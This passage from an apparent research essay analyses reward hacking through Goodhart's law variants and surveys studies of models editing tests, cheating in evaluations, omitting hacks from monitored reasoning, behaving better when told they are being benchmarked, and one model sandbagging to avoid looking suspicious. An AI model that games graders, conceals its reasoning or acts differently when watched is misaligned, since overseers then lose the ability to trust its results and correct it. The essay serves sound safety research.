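Accidental steering and coordination failures involve no adversary, so "multi-agent" is a wider category than "adversarial". The other three multi-agent failures describe many reward hacks well if we treat the policy as the adversary and the training algorithm as its victim. A policy that edits its tests changes the scoring rules, which is goal co-option. A policy that deletes an error log before the grader reads it filters the evidence. A policy that finds answers a reward model overrates exploits weak spots in the victim's model.

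But Manheim doesn't treat the policy as an opponent, and he classifies the deleted target file as a single-agent failure. He seems to reason that the program was the only system optimizing anything in the scenario, and that its designers were outside it. However, the program got a perfect score by its own measure, while the designers, who wanted a working program, did badly because of it. If we include them as an agent, the case meets Manheim's definition of a multi-agent failure.

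There is no neutral way to decide whether a policy that games its reward counts as a second agent. A designer who thinks of training as a search through programs will see the policy as a bad search result and count only one agent, the designer. Someone who gives the trained policy a task and a password, then finds that it has changed the tests, will count the policy as an agent too. This second description becomes more natural as policies act on their own for longer and adapt to people's attempts to stop them.

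### Agents and statistics

An early critic of the four variants objected that the adversarial one is defined by who is involved, while the others are mostly defined by how the metric M and the goal G are related. This difference makes it hard to show that the categories don't overlap or that they cover every case. The critic also found the adversarial variant too broad to be very useful, but later accepted the mix of definitions because no single formalism seemed to fit everything people call Goodhart's law.

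Manheim replied that he and Garrabrant had always said the adversarial variant was less clear than the others and needed more work. He mainly argued that every multi-agent failure is also one of the single-agent failures, caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. He develops this idea in his 2019 paper, where he argues that agents have to use simplified models of the world and of each other, and that an opponent can exploit only the ways in which such models already fail.

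This answers the objection, but if an adversary always works through noise, unfamiliar cases or causal interventions, then "adversarial" explains why a failure happened and not how M diverged from G. The adversarial variant is then no longer an alternative to the other three, and anyone who labels a hack adversarial still has to say which of them the adversary used.

*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* goes further and leaves out the agents' motives. It treats reward hacking as a property of the evaluator, the component that scores the work. Two systems with the same evaluator can differ in how hard they search for high scores, but neither has to be hostile for the gap between the score and the intended goal to matter. This account fits the boat example well, because the score was a poor guide to racing whichever policy steered the boat.

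A description that mentions only the evaluator works less well for the model that protects another goal. Suppose the evaluator is perfect and gives full marks only for good work. The model does good work in training and gets full marks, then behaves differently once it is deployed. The scores were accurate, but they failed to predict the later behavior because it depended on the model's goal, which the description leaves out.

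### Gaming as a causal act

Economists and computer scientists have studied a version of this problem in which people take the place of policies. In strategic classification, an institution such as a bank, school or employer uses a formula to judge people, who then change their behavior to get a better result. AIhub's *Strategic instrumental variable regression* (2021) connects this to Goodhart's law and describes the standard model as a repeated Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a rule and the other responds.

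Much of the early work on strategic classification treated every response to a scoring formula as an attack. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) points out that people may also respond by getting better at what the formula is meant to measure. Suppose a software company's hiring formula rewards contributions to public software projects. An applicant who contributes more has improved if contributing makes people better engineers, but has only gamed the formula if good engineers merely tend to contribute more. The two cases differ in whether contributing causes skill, and the applicant's motive may be the same in both.

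In their model, a person with features x chooses the change a that maximizes f(x + a) − c(a; x), where f is the formula's score and c is the cost of the change. The formula encourages improvement if these changes raise the average of the quality it is supposed to predict, and gaming otherwise. In reward-hacking terms, f is M and the quality is G.

It might seem that a formula encourages gaming whenever it relies on a feature that has no effect on quality. Miller and colleagues show that this is wrong. Suppose skill depends on practice, the formula looks only at an applicant's portfolio, and the portfolio has no effect on skill. If an applicant changes practice by u and the portfolio by v, let the cost be

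½(Au² + 2Buv + Cv²), with AC − B² = 1.

For applicants who want only a high score, the best response is u = −B and v = A, so average skill changes by −B. The sign of B depends on whether practice and portfolio work help or hinder each other. If B = −0.5, they take less effort together than separately, perhaps because practice produces things to put in the portfolio, and skill rises by 0.5. If B = 0.5, they compete for the applicant's time, and skill falls by 0.5. If B = 0, skill stays the same.

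A policy that seeks a reward M may raise the designer's goal G, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on which ways of raising M are easiest. A critic of the four variants similarly suggested that wireheading might be an adversarial failure in which deceiving the principal is easier than doing the job. If the designer locks the test files, one kind of deception becomes harder, and the agent may start repairing programs even though it still seeks the same reward.

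The comparison with job applicants is imperfect because applicants weigh the effort of a behavior themselves, whereas in training much of the obstacle to a behavior is how hard it is for the algorithm to find. Averages can also hide gaming. Suppose a coding agent repairs 200 of 1,000 programs before training and 350 after it, but also learns to edit the tests for another 400. Average quality has risen, so the reward encourages improvement by the definition above, even though more of the passes come from edited tests than from repairs. Miller and colleagues also define improvement for each individual, which here would mean checking each task. That check would show no gain on the 400 tasks if the agent couldn't have repaired those programs before training either.

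Designers can't avoid the causal question by choosing the formula carefully. Miller and colleagues prove that finding formulas that encourage improvement is at least as hard as working out which features cause which, because a general method for the first could also be used for the second. They add that "gaming" usually expresses the point of view of whoever runs the system, and they cite work arguing that people can have legitimate reasons to game a rule that judges them. Their formal definition classifies a response by its effect on quality, not its legitimacy, so it applies equally to an enemy, an employee or a job applicant.

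## What does the evidence show about whether policies game rewards knowingly?

Garrabrant's original adversary knows that the regulator is optimizing M and acts on that knowledge. A policy trained on M could behave the same way without knowing why its actions earned reward, so a hack alone doesn't show that the policy games its reward knowingly.

It is hard to tell whether a policy games rewards knowingly, partly because a policy can have knowledge without using it. A coding agent may be able to predict what the grader will accept, and to tell that the designer would object to a skipped test, yet still skip the test out of habit. Similarly, a driver who has just moved may turn toward the old address despite knowing where they now live.

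Early hacks don't raise the question of knowledge. The agent steering the boat in CoastRunners, for example, had no concept of a race. Language models do have the relevant knowledge, and it seems to matter. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) looked for signs that models could judge their own solutions, predict the evaluator's verdict and identify a way to exploit the evaluator. In its coding environment, the only models that visibly hacked were those that showed a measurable grasp of the evaluator when researchers probed for it directly. Some models had this grasp but hacked less, apparently because of safety training. So knowing how to fool a grader may be necessary for this kind of hacking, but it isn't sufficient.

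### Asking the model afterwards

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes tests of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, by METR, an organization that evaluates what AI models can do. On HCAST, a broad set of software tasks, o3 hacked in 0.7% of runs. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, hacking was more than 43 times as common, which implies a rate of at least 30%. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually hacked in every run. METR suggests that o3 hacked more on RE-Bench because it could see the whole scoring function, though harder tasks or different supporting software could also explain the difference.

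In one run, METR asked o3 for a fast program. The program it wrote fetched the correct answer that the scoring system had already computed and interfered with the timing. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

That result shows that o3 could recognize the plan as unwanted when asked, but not that it had done so when it wrote the plan. By the time METR asked, o3 had the plan in its context and could judge it much as it would judge somebody else's. The answer might also reflect a habit, learned in training, of confessing whenever a question sounds suspicious. A model with that habit would say "no" about honest work too. METR's other results count against this explanation, because on some tasks o3 reliably answered that its hacks did match the user's intentions.

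Other models admit less. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five models on hacking exercises with fixed limits, such as allowing them to attack a simulated target but not the machine they were running on. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that all five attempted to cheat, a word AISI uses without implying an intent to deceive. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026), AISI ran each model 475 times, and ThreatCluster's *AI Models Caught Cheating in Cybersecurity Evaluations* (2026) gives cheating rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. When AISI asked the models about their conduct, they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. They often acknowledged the action but called it allowed, which AISI thinks may sometimes be a genuine misunderstanding.

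A denial is therefore as hard to interpret as an admission. A model that says its action was allowed may have misread the rules, may have learned to defend its actions, or may be lying.

### Telling the agent not to cheat

If an agent cheats because it has misunderstood the task, a clear instruction should stop it. METR tested this on a task where o3 often hacked, running it 20 times with each of several added instructions. Telling o3 to solve the task as intended, not to cheat, or not to reward hack made almost no difference, and o3 still planned a hack in most runs. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 hacked in 14 of 20 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 46% and 88%, and METR concedes that o3 could probably tell the scenario was contrived. METR had also paid people to attempt its tasks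 and offered them more for a high score, but it knows of only one who cheated in a comparable way.

Zhong and colleagues got a very different result with small programming puzzles in which two tests required different outputs for the same input. All their prompts forbade changing the tests. The loosest prompt also asked the agent to pass every test, while the strictest told it to stop and explain the problem if the tests were flawed. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% with the loosest prompt to 1% with the strictest.

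Some of that 92% may have come from agents reasonably guessing what the user wanted. The loosest prompt asked for a pass on every test, which an agent could achieve by writing code that recognized the tests, without editing any of them. That explanation is weaker for the strictest prompt, which told agents to stop instead. Under that prompt, GPT-5 still cheated 54% of the time on contradictory tasks built from real software projects.

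Zhong and colleagues then gave agents a phrase they could submit to hand the task to a human, which ended the run immediately. GPT-5's cheating rate on these tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. GPT-5 and o3 could already explain the problem in words before the phrase was added, so much of their cheating may have come from a habit of submitting something that passes, which weakened once they had another recognized way to finish. But an agent that wanted a high score might also have submitted the phrase if it guessed that the grader would approve.

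*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) put the shortcut in the data instead of the tests. Agents had to predict a number for each record in a table. In one task, the records came from devices, and each device's true values were offset from what the features would suggest by an amount particular to that device. The same devices appeared in the training data and the public test, so an agent could raise its public score by looking up a device's past values instead of learning a rule. This approach failed on a hidden test with new devices.

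Across seven agents and three such tasks, 57.1% of runs contained reward hacking, as judged by two language models. Under the basic instructions, the agents' only stated goal was to get the best score, so looking up old values was arguably what the user had asked for. A second version of the prompt included an explicit warning against such shortcuts, but 54.0% of runs with the warning still contained hacking, compared with 60.2% without it.

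The effect of telling a model not to hack also varies widely between models. *Reward Hacking* summarizes Anthropic's report on the abilities and risks of Claude Mythos Preview (its system card). The summary gives hacking rates on impossible tasks with and without an instruction not to hack.

| Source | Model and task | Looser prompt | Stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | GPT-5, contradictory puzzles | 92% | 1% |
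| Prasad and colleagues | GPT-5.4, data tasks | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| Prasad and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6, data tasks | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Prasad and colleagues | DeepSeek V4 Pro, data tasks | 51.1% | 59.4% |
| *Reward Hacking* | Claude Mythos Preview, impossible coding tasks | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| *Reward Hacking* | Claude Opus 4.6, impossible coding tasks | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| *Reward Hacking* | Claude Mythos Preview, impossible computer-use tasks | 13.3% | 3.8% |
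| *Reward Hacking* | Claude Opus 4.6, impossible computer-use tasks | 24.0% | 31.6% |

When an agent keeps using a hack despite an explicit ban, ignorance of the rule is no longer a good explanation. The agent may be putting the score ahead of obedience, or it may be acting from habit, like a driver who turns toward an old address. A large fall in hacking after a ban is also ambiguous. The agent may have learned something about the user's wishes from the instruction, or it may have taken the instruction as a sign that someone would be checking.

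### Reading the reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this reasoning might show whether they had the designer's wishes in mind. METR built a classifier to look for reasoning about hacks, and OpenAI ran it on 2,752 of METR's past queries to o3. OpenAI then returned the 15 highest-scoring cases and 10 chosen at random from the rest. METR's staff read the flagged reasoning and found that it did discuss hacking, in terms much like those in o3's output.

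Prasad and colleagues used a language model to check whether agents showed awareness of the shortcut in the runs that both of their judges had classed as hacking. Six of the seven agents did so in at least 88% of these runs. But an agent can be aware of a shortcut without recognizing that it is illegitimate. DeepSeek V4 Pro described the shortcut as a successful strategy in 77.9% of its hacking runs and explicitly questioned its validity in only 1.1%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 43.2% and 34.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 therefore comes much closer to knowingly departing from the designer's wishes, although the two models would score similarly on a single measure of awareness.

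In a further experiment, Prasad and colleagues made agents label each attempt as valid or invalid and justify the label. This requirement also did little to change the agents' behavior. They hacked in 56.3% of runs with it and 55.6% of runs without it.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) argues that hacks in its game environments are intentional. It contrasts them with the innocent mistake of a child playing Tower of Hanoi, who may occasionally put a larger disk on a smaller one even after hearing the rules. Models sometimes stated the rules, dismissed the legitimate options and then hacked. A model that had hacked once in a game almost always did so again, which the paper also takes as a sign of deliberate exploitation. Repetition rules out chance, but a habit would also produce it. The models' stated reasoning is better evidence, provided it had some influence on the hack.

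The justification a model gives for an action may not be its reason for taking it. The model might decide on an action and write a plausible justification afterwards, or write one it has learned to attach to similar actions. In one of Zhong and colleagues' tasks, the instructions asked Claude Opus 4.1 to replace outdated settings, but a doctored test required the old settings to take priority. Claude made the test pass and explained that the old behavior should remain for "backward compatibility". Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether Claude had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task, and another model checking for cheating accepted the explanation.

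A model's silence about cheating is no easier to interpret. The models in AISI's tests often didn't mention the cheating in their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7, which decides how much to write before each action, rarely wrote anything before the actions that AISI classed as cheating. In other cases, a model asked itself whether an action would be cheating and then took it.

When an agent's written reasoning doesn't mention a hack, how much we can infer from that probably depends on how difficult the hack is. According to METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025), when a model needed written reasoning to make use of a clue, that reasoning almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to notice. An elaborate exploit that left no trace in the reasoning would therefore be surprising. Deleting a test takes one command and no planning, so an agent could do it knowingly or out of habit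 and write nothing in either case.

### Changing what the model believes about the grader

A better test is to change what a policy believes about its grader and see whether its behavior changes too. A policy that skips tests out of habit should keep skipping them, whereas one that acts on its knowledge of the grader should adjust. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, ran this test in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*.

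The researchers first wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos, and trained a model on them so that it would learn their claims as facts. They chose this over a note in the prompt, which would have been simpler, because a capable model might have disbelieved the note or recognized it as a test. The documents described what people and graders preferred but never how an AI behaved, so that the model would have no behavior to copy.

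Changing only the model's belief about the grader couldn't show whether the model was trying to please the grader. A model that learned that the grader liked a certain coding style sometimes concluded that users must like it too, and might have used the style to please them. So the researchers trained two copies with opposite beliefs. In one copy's training documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other copy's documents, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished. The first copy should put finishing the task ahead of honesty more often than the second if the model follows the grader, and less often if it follows the leadership.

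The test task required the model to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish. The researchers tested versions of o3 saved during a training run focused on capabilities, with no safety training. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the rates were 40% and 24%.

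Differences between percentages can mislead when the rates are near 0% or 100%, so for most of their comparisons the researchers used the log-odds gap,

gap = ln[p₁/(1 − p₁)] − ln[p₂/(1 − p₂)],

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates in the two copies. Applied to the promise task, the formula gives about 0.75 for the early version and 4.2 for the late one. In other words, believing that the grader rewarded finishing roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise early in training, and multiplied them by about 68 late in training.

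This is the strongest evidence so far that some policies act on what they know about the measure, but all the o3 results come from one training run, and training a model on fictional documents might change more than the intended belief. The researchers also had to adjust their method extensively before it worked reliably, so a small gap in another model might mean only that the training hadn't instilled the belief.

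Højmark and colleagues applied the same method to policies that tamper with tests. They used two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, which Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks until both learned to edit the test files. They gave the models documents about a harmless matter of coding style that didn't mention test files or exploits. The hacking training increased the shift toward the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5.

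Both models had learned much the same hack, but the first seems to have learned a general tendency to please graders, while the second may have learned mostly a habit. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the documents described OpenAI's grader and leadership, which are less relevant to Kimi K2.5, a model from another company. Redwood Research had independently formed the same impression of the two models during training. If that impression is right, we can't tell from a hack alone whether a policy is acting knowingly, even when the hack is as blatant as rewriting the tests.

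A policy may also represent its grader internally without mentioning it in its written reasoning. Højmark and colleagues cite evidence of this from several of Anthropic's system cards. For Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor that reads the network's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, in cases where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. Claude Fable 5 represented easily hacked environments differently from others. When researchers suppressed its internal representation of the grader, its behavior changed and it earned less reward.

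### Hacking with permission

Another way to test whether a policy registers the designer's wishes is to change those wishes while keeping the hack the same. *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, which Anthropic researchers published in November 2025, is relevant here. According to Højmark and colleagues' summary of work in this area, training a model on overt reward hacking made it behave worse in unrelated situations. The effect was weaker when the training prompts presented the hack as acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting.

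A model that learns to skip tests with permission and one that learns to skip them without it perform the same actions for the same reward, yet they behave differently in other situations. This is hard to explain if training only strengthens particular habits, so the effect of training must also depend on whether the hack broke the rules. One explanation is that a model which repeatedly does what its designers forbid becomes more like an agent that ignores its designers, while a model with permission does not.

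On this account, the policy's understanding of what the designer wants affects what it learns from a hack, but its conflict with the designer results from training. This fits the broad reading of the adversarial variant, in which training can create an adversary, better than the narrow one. Højmark and colleagues note that models trained with inoculation prompts can still generalize in undesirable ways.

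### When training rewards silence

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a case in which training produced concealment by accident. The case matters because concealment looks like the clearest sign of an adversary, since a person who hides what they are doing usually knows that somebody would object. In a small training run that was not part of any released model, a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts also covered the model's written reasoning. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the run, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

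The 61% drop is in vocabulary, not in the number of openly discussed hacks, which probably fell much less. If the first part of the run contained 100 hacks and hacking rose to 126, in line with the features of the solutions, silent hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while open ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. On these assumptions, the penalty mostly added silent hacks and removed few open ones.

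In a comparable run, the system that assigned the penalty could no longer see the model's reasoning, and the amount of talk about hacking stayed roughly constant. So the penalty probably caused the silence, but this doesn't show that the model was hiding anything on purpose. Selection can produce concealment without intent, as it did when peppered moths became darker in sooty English towns because birds ate more of the pale ones.

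The numbers can also be explained without a strategy. Google's run had about 13 silent hacks for every 100 open ones at the start and about 57 at the end. If each update made silent hacks just 1% more common relative to open ones, about 150 updates would produce that change. This requires only that the model vary in how much it writes and that training penalize attempts that mention the hack.

But selection and strategy can occur together, because training might also favor a policy that has worked out that its reasoning is being monitored. Removing the monitor after training could help distinguish the two explanations. A policy that omits reasoning out of habit should keep omitting it, whereas a strategic policy should write more freely when it believes it is unmonitored. Google's comparison doesn't test this, because it removed the monitor during training rather than after the model had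 learned to omit the reasoning. For now, the result is good evidence that training can select for concealment, but weak evidence that it produced a model that conceals its reasoning strategically.

### Do the newest models hide what they do?

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that comes closer to the right test, although it measures the hacking and not the reasoning. The experiment placed Anthropic's Claude models in an environment with a tempting shortcut. In some runs, the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior. That line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but cut the rate of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%.

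Fable 5.2 seems to have used the information that someone was watching, whereas a habit of taking shortcuts would not depend on that information. The line about being watched may also have reminded the model that its conduct mattered, in which case it was responding to the designer's wishes and not to the risk of getting caught. The author calls the work very tentative, and it compares the models in only one environment.

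This complicates the newest models' good results. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, began publishing reward-hacking rates in December 2026, based on 25 scenarios in 11 environments. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports a rate of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Fable 5.2 scored 4.1%, according to a Taiwanese news report by 何 (2026), *OpenAI與Anthropic新模型評測出爐 複雜任務作弊率大降至5%以下*. On peralice's unfinished benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, versus about 30% for the next best model.

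These rates are far below those of 2025 for the best models, and some of the improvement is probably real. But a policy that cheats less when it suspects a test will look better in tests than it is. In some runs that peralice first took for false alarms, Fable 5.2 had reported using slightly different numbers from those in its code, and the difference changed what the solution did.

### Knowledge without a separate goal

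Even conclusive evidence that a policy knows it is gaming its reward would not show that it meets the strictest definition of an adversary, which also requires a separate goal that the hack serves. Someone who cheats in a pub quiz knows the rules and knows that the host would object, but may want only to win. Højmark and colleagues' method can't distinguish a policy that seeks the grader's approval as an end in itself from one that seeks it to protect some other aim, because both would change their behavior when their beliefs about the grader changed.

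One incident from Anthropic's testing may go further. Højmark and colleagues cite the system card for Claude Mythos, which describes a model that gained unauthorized access to a task's correct answers. The model then deliberately submitted a worse solution than it could have, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A policy optimizing only for the task score would have submitted the correct answers.

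But a policy that only seeks reward might do the same if it expects a penalty for getting caught. Suppose a perfect answer scores 1 but has a 30% chance of exposure, which would reduce the score to 0. Its average score is 0.7. A degraded answer that scores 0.9 and has a 5% chance of exposure averages 0.855, so submitting it gives a higher expected M. Evidence of a separate goal would have to come from a case in which the policy accepts less reward than it could have expected, even after accounting for the risk of getting caught.

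## Can one hack belong to several variants?

One hack can belong to several variants. Two mechanisms may be at work at once, each label may describe a different optimizer (the designer, the training algorithm or the policy), or the case may be vague, so that no further fact about it would settle which label applies. Naming the optimizer settles some disputes over labels, and better evidence settles others, but a vague case can be settled only by deciding how to use the labels.

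### Two mechanisms at once

Suppose a project has an unreliable test that a broken program passes 5% of the time, depending on timing. A coding agent changes a settings file so that the test runner tries the test up to 50 times and reports a pass if any run succeeds. The broken program now passes 92% of the time. The hack is regressional because it selects lucky results, and causal because the agent changed how the project computes its score. It needs both mechanisms, because the extra runs would achieve nothing if the test were reliable, and the program would still pass only 5% of the time if the settings file were locked.

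Manheim and Garrabrant allow the variants to combine. They describe adversaries as acting "following any of the earlier paradigms", and call the normal cobra effect a form of causal Goodhart.

In his 2019 paper, Manheim leaves the adversarial variant off his list of single-agent failures, which has one regressional failure, two extremal ones and one causal one. He writes that agents in a group can "stumble into or intentionally exploit" these failures. On this view, an adversary is a possible cause of a failure, not a separate kind of failure. Manheim was less sure about his list of five multi-agent failures. In *Some Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions*, he wrote that he intended the list to cover every case without overlap but wasn't sure he had achieved either goal.

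The proposal that matches the variants to gaps between specifications of a task had a similar problem. One of the researchers behind it first grouped the adversarial variant with tampering but later decided this was wrong, and in the published version the researchers say it is unclear how the variant fits. They also doubted their distinction between regressional and extremal failures. In their scheme, a poor choice of formalism leads to regressional failures, but a formalism can also be systematically wrong in a way that leads to extremal ones.

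The same oversight can lead to any of the three non-adversarial variants. Manheim and Garrabrant discuss a regulator who overlooks an additional cause X of the proxy M, so that M depends on both X and the goal G. For a coding agent, X could be how busy the test machine is, since some bugs show up only on a busy machine. If X varies in the same way as the errors the designer already allowed for, overlooking it makes a regressional failure worse. If the machine is nearly always busy but on rare occasions idle, and idleness hides every timing bug, the failure is extremal. If the agent shuts down other programs to make the machine idle, the failure is causal. Shutting down programs is clearly different from waiting for a quiet moment, so the causal case is easy to distinguish. But the regressional and extremal cases are at opposite ends of a continuous range of ways X can vary, with no definite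 point where one becomes the other.

### Labels that move

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* uses long answers to illustrate both the extremal and the causal variant. In its extremal example, longer answers are always better in the reward model's training data, but this stops being true beyond some length. In its causal example, length correlates with quality only because informative answers tend to be long.

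An answer can be an extremal failure without being a causal one, and vice versa. Suppose that in the training data, a typical 200-word answer contains four useful facts and a typical 400-word answer contains eight. A 3,000-word answer with sixty facts is an extremal failure if readers wanted only ten. Its length still reflects how informative it is, but is far outside the familiar range. A 400-word answer with four facts and a lot of padding has an ordinary length, but it is a causal failure because the policy added length without adding information.

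But the padded answer could also count as extremal, since the training data contained few answers with so many words and so few facts. Whether it is unfamiliar depends on whether we describe answers by length alone or by both length and content. The causal label also depends on how we define it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* treats the causal variant as a generalization of the regressional one and predicts that the two will look alike in its experiments. Under that definition, every regressional failure is also causal. Manheim and Garrabrant, however, reserve the causal label for interventions.

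One writer applied the four variants to agreement, which people often take as a sign that they are right. Someone who gains power may get more agreement without being right any more often. The writer first called this failure adversarial, then causal, then regressional, then adversarial again, and invited readers to argue that it was extremal.

Part of the difficulty is that the description covers different situations. Employees who flatter a manager to get promoted are exploiting the manager's trust in agreement, which fits the adversarial label. Employees who defer without realizing it aren't exploiting anything, and the manager's power then works more like noise. More detail would tell us which situation we are in, but it wouldn't settle where ordinary power ends and extreme power begins. The writer classified power as regressional and being dictator of a small country as the matching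 extremal case, but admitted that these were the same type of error on very different scales.

A reader suggested telling the regressional and extremal variants apart by when the measure fails. The failure is regressional if the measure stops working as soon as someone optimizes it, and extremal if it works for a while first. The reader's regressional example was an empty inbox, which is a decent sign that someone has dealt with their messages until they set up a filter that deletes everything. But by Manheim and Garrabrant's definitions, the filter is a causal failure, because it empties the inbox without dealing with any messages. The rule also misclassifies the standard regressional case, since with bell-shaped noise, the goal G keeps rising however hard someone selects for the measure M.

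### Four tests for a coding agent

Suppose a trained coding agent passes the tests on 900 of 1,000 tasks. It repaired the program in 500 of these and edited the tests in the other 400. For each variant, the designer can change one thing and see whether the 400 false passes stop.

| Variant | What the designer changes | If the false passes stop | If they continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Scores the same submissions again with fresh noise | They were lucky results | The submissions beat the grader reliably |
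| Extremal | Retrains the agent while holding it near its starting behavior | The hack depended on leaving familiar behavior | The hack was already within easy reach |
| Causal | Puts the grader out of the agent's reach | The agent had to interfere with the grader | The agent has another way to get a false pass |
| Adversarial | Changes what the agent knows about the measure | The agent was acting on that knowledge | The agent hacks from habit, or doesn't believe the new information |

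To check for the regressional variant, the designer reruns every test with new random seeds and timing. The edited tests pass again because the edits are still there, so noise caused none of the 400 false passes.

Fresh noise would expose some hacks that Prasad and colleagues found in their data tasks. One task contained no signal to learn, so a better public score mostly reflected luck. An agent that tries many versions and keeps the luckiest is doing its own regressional selection. In all 41 runs on this task that both judges classed as hacking, the evidence was in the agent's sequence of steps, not directly visible in its code. More generally, hacking runs tended to keep more of the versions that did well on the visible score. Compared with an honest run by the same model under the same conditions, a hacking run had more versions marked as worth keeping about 76% of the time. The judges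 could see these records, so the link may partly reflect what they were looking for.

For the extremal test, the designer retrains the agent with a penalty on KL divergence. Fewer false passes would be weak evidence, because less training also reduces hacking, and in the OpenAI experiments the penalty affected the gold score in much the same way as stopping early. The designer should therefore compare the agents trained with and without the penalty at a point where they repair the same number of programs.

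If the false passes continue, the result is also hard to interpret. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* points out that a well-targeted change can alter a policy's behavior substantially with only a small KL divergence. For example, if the starting policy edits the tests in one of every 1,000 attempts, a policy that produces only attempts of that kind has a KL divergence of ln 1,000, or about 6.9. Picking the best of 60,000 answers, as the OpenAI researchers did, corresponds to about 10. The policy could therefore come to use the hack in every attempt with a smaller KL divergence than that experiment reached. It is also unclear whether something the starting policy did once in 1,000 attempts counts as familiar.

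For the causal test, the designer copies each finished program to another machine and runs the original tests there. All 400 false passes disappear immediately, which shows that they depended on the agent's access to the tests. But further training may produce a different hack, such as code that recognizes particular tests, as in Zhong and colleagues' experiments.

*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar difference between two coding environments. Where the agent could edit the tests, 98.2% of the shortcuts in the evaluation data involved editing them. Where it could not, the shortcuts were mostly fixed outputs or special cases for the visible examples. The prompts also differed, so the ability to edit tests may not explain the whole difference. One prompt told the agent to get a pass by any means necessary, and the other said that printing the expected outputs counted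 as success. Under a neutral prompt in the environment with read-only tests, only 0.9% of 4,000 attempts contained shortcuts.

For the adversarial test, the designer changes the agent's beliefs about the grader, as Højmark and colleagues did. For example, the designer could convince the agent that the project's tests no longer count and that a hidden set will determine its reward. Banning cheating would not be enough, because the agent would learn what the designer wants but nothing about the measure. In *CS2881r Week 8 When Agents Prefer Hacking to Failure*, a course project, agents often hacked impossible tasks despite an explicit ban, and often acknowledged that they were being dishonest. They evidently knew about the ban, but they might or might not have hacked a test they believed no longer counted.

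The same hack can test positive for several variants, because each diagnostic test removes something the hack may need, and a hack may need more than one of these things. If the false passes stop when the designer locks the tests that grade the agent, and also when the agent believes those tests don't count, the hack is causal and, on a broad definition, adversarial.

A negative result is less informative because the agent may have a backup. An agent that can both edit tests and recognize them may keep getting false passes when the designer blocks only one method, even though both methods work. The designer would have to block both at once to see that the false passes depend on them.

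### From lucky accident to settled strategy

A hack's labels can also change during training while the hack stays the same. Suppose that in one of every 10,000 attempts, an early version of the agent happens to rename a folder while tidying up. The test runner then finds no tests, and the grader counts zero failures as a pass.

At this stage, the training algorithm is selecting for luck, so its failure looks regressional. Because the luck is in the attempt rather than the grader, scoring the same submission again would produce another pass, and the designer would have to repeat the whole attempt to expose the luck.

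If each update raises the odds of renaming the folder by 5%, the agent renames it in 1% of attempts after about 95 updates, in half after about 190 and in 99% after about 285. By then, repeating the attempt usually gives the same result, so luck no longer explains the pass. The extremal label fits better, because a pass was good evidence of a repair only among attempts by the starting policy, which hardly ever renamed the folder.

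Later the agent may learn to find the tests wherever they are and to move them only when it can't fix the bug, which is a more flexible way of intervening on the measure. If it also leaves the tests alone whenever the task description says the designer will restore the folder, it is acting on what it knows about the grader, and the adversarial label becomes plausible.

From the designer's point of view, however, the hack was causal from the start, since even the accidental renaming produced a pass without a repair. The physical action was also the same at every stage, but the agent's reason for performing it, its frequency, and the conditions under which it occurred changed.

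*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes a similar escalation, from passively exploiting noise in the signal to actively manipulating the environment, as policies become more capable, but it compares different hacks rather than following one through training. *SimHack* (2026) provides a way to follow one. Its programming environments give 0.5 points for code that compiles and 3 points for passing either the real tests or a weaker check, so an honest solution and a hack can both earn the full 3.5. The researchers record the text, label and reward of the attempts at every training step. This record can show when a hack became common, but it can't easily show when the policy went from hacking out of habit to hacking deliberately, because the labels describe the submitted code and not the reason for it.

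### Two questions instead of one label

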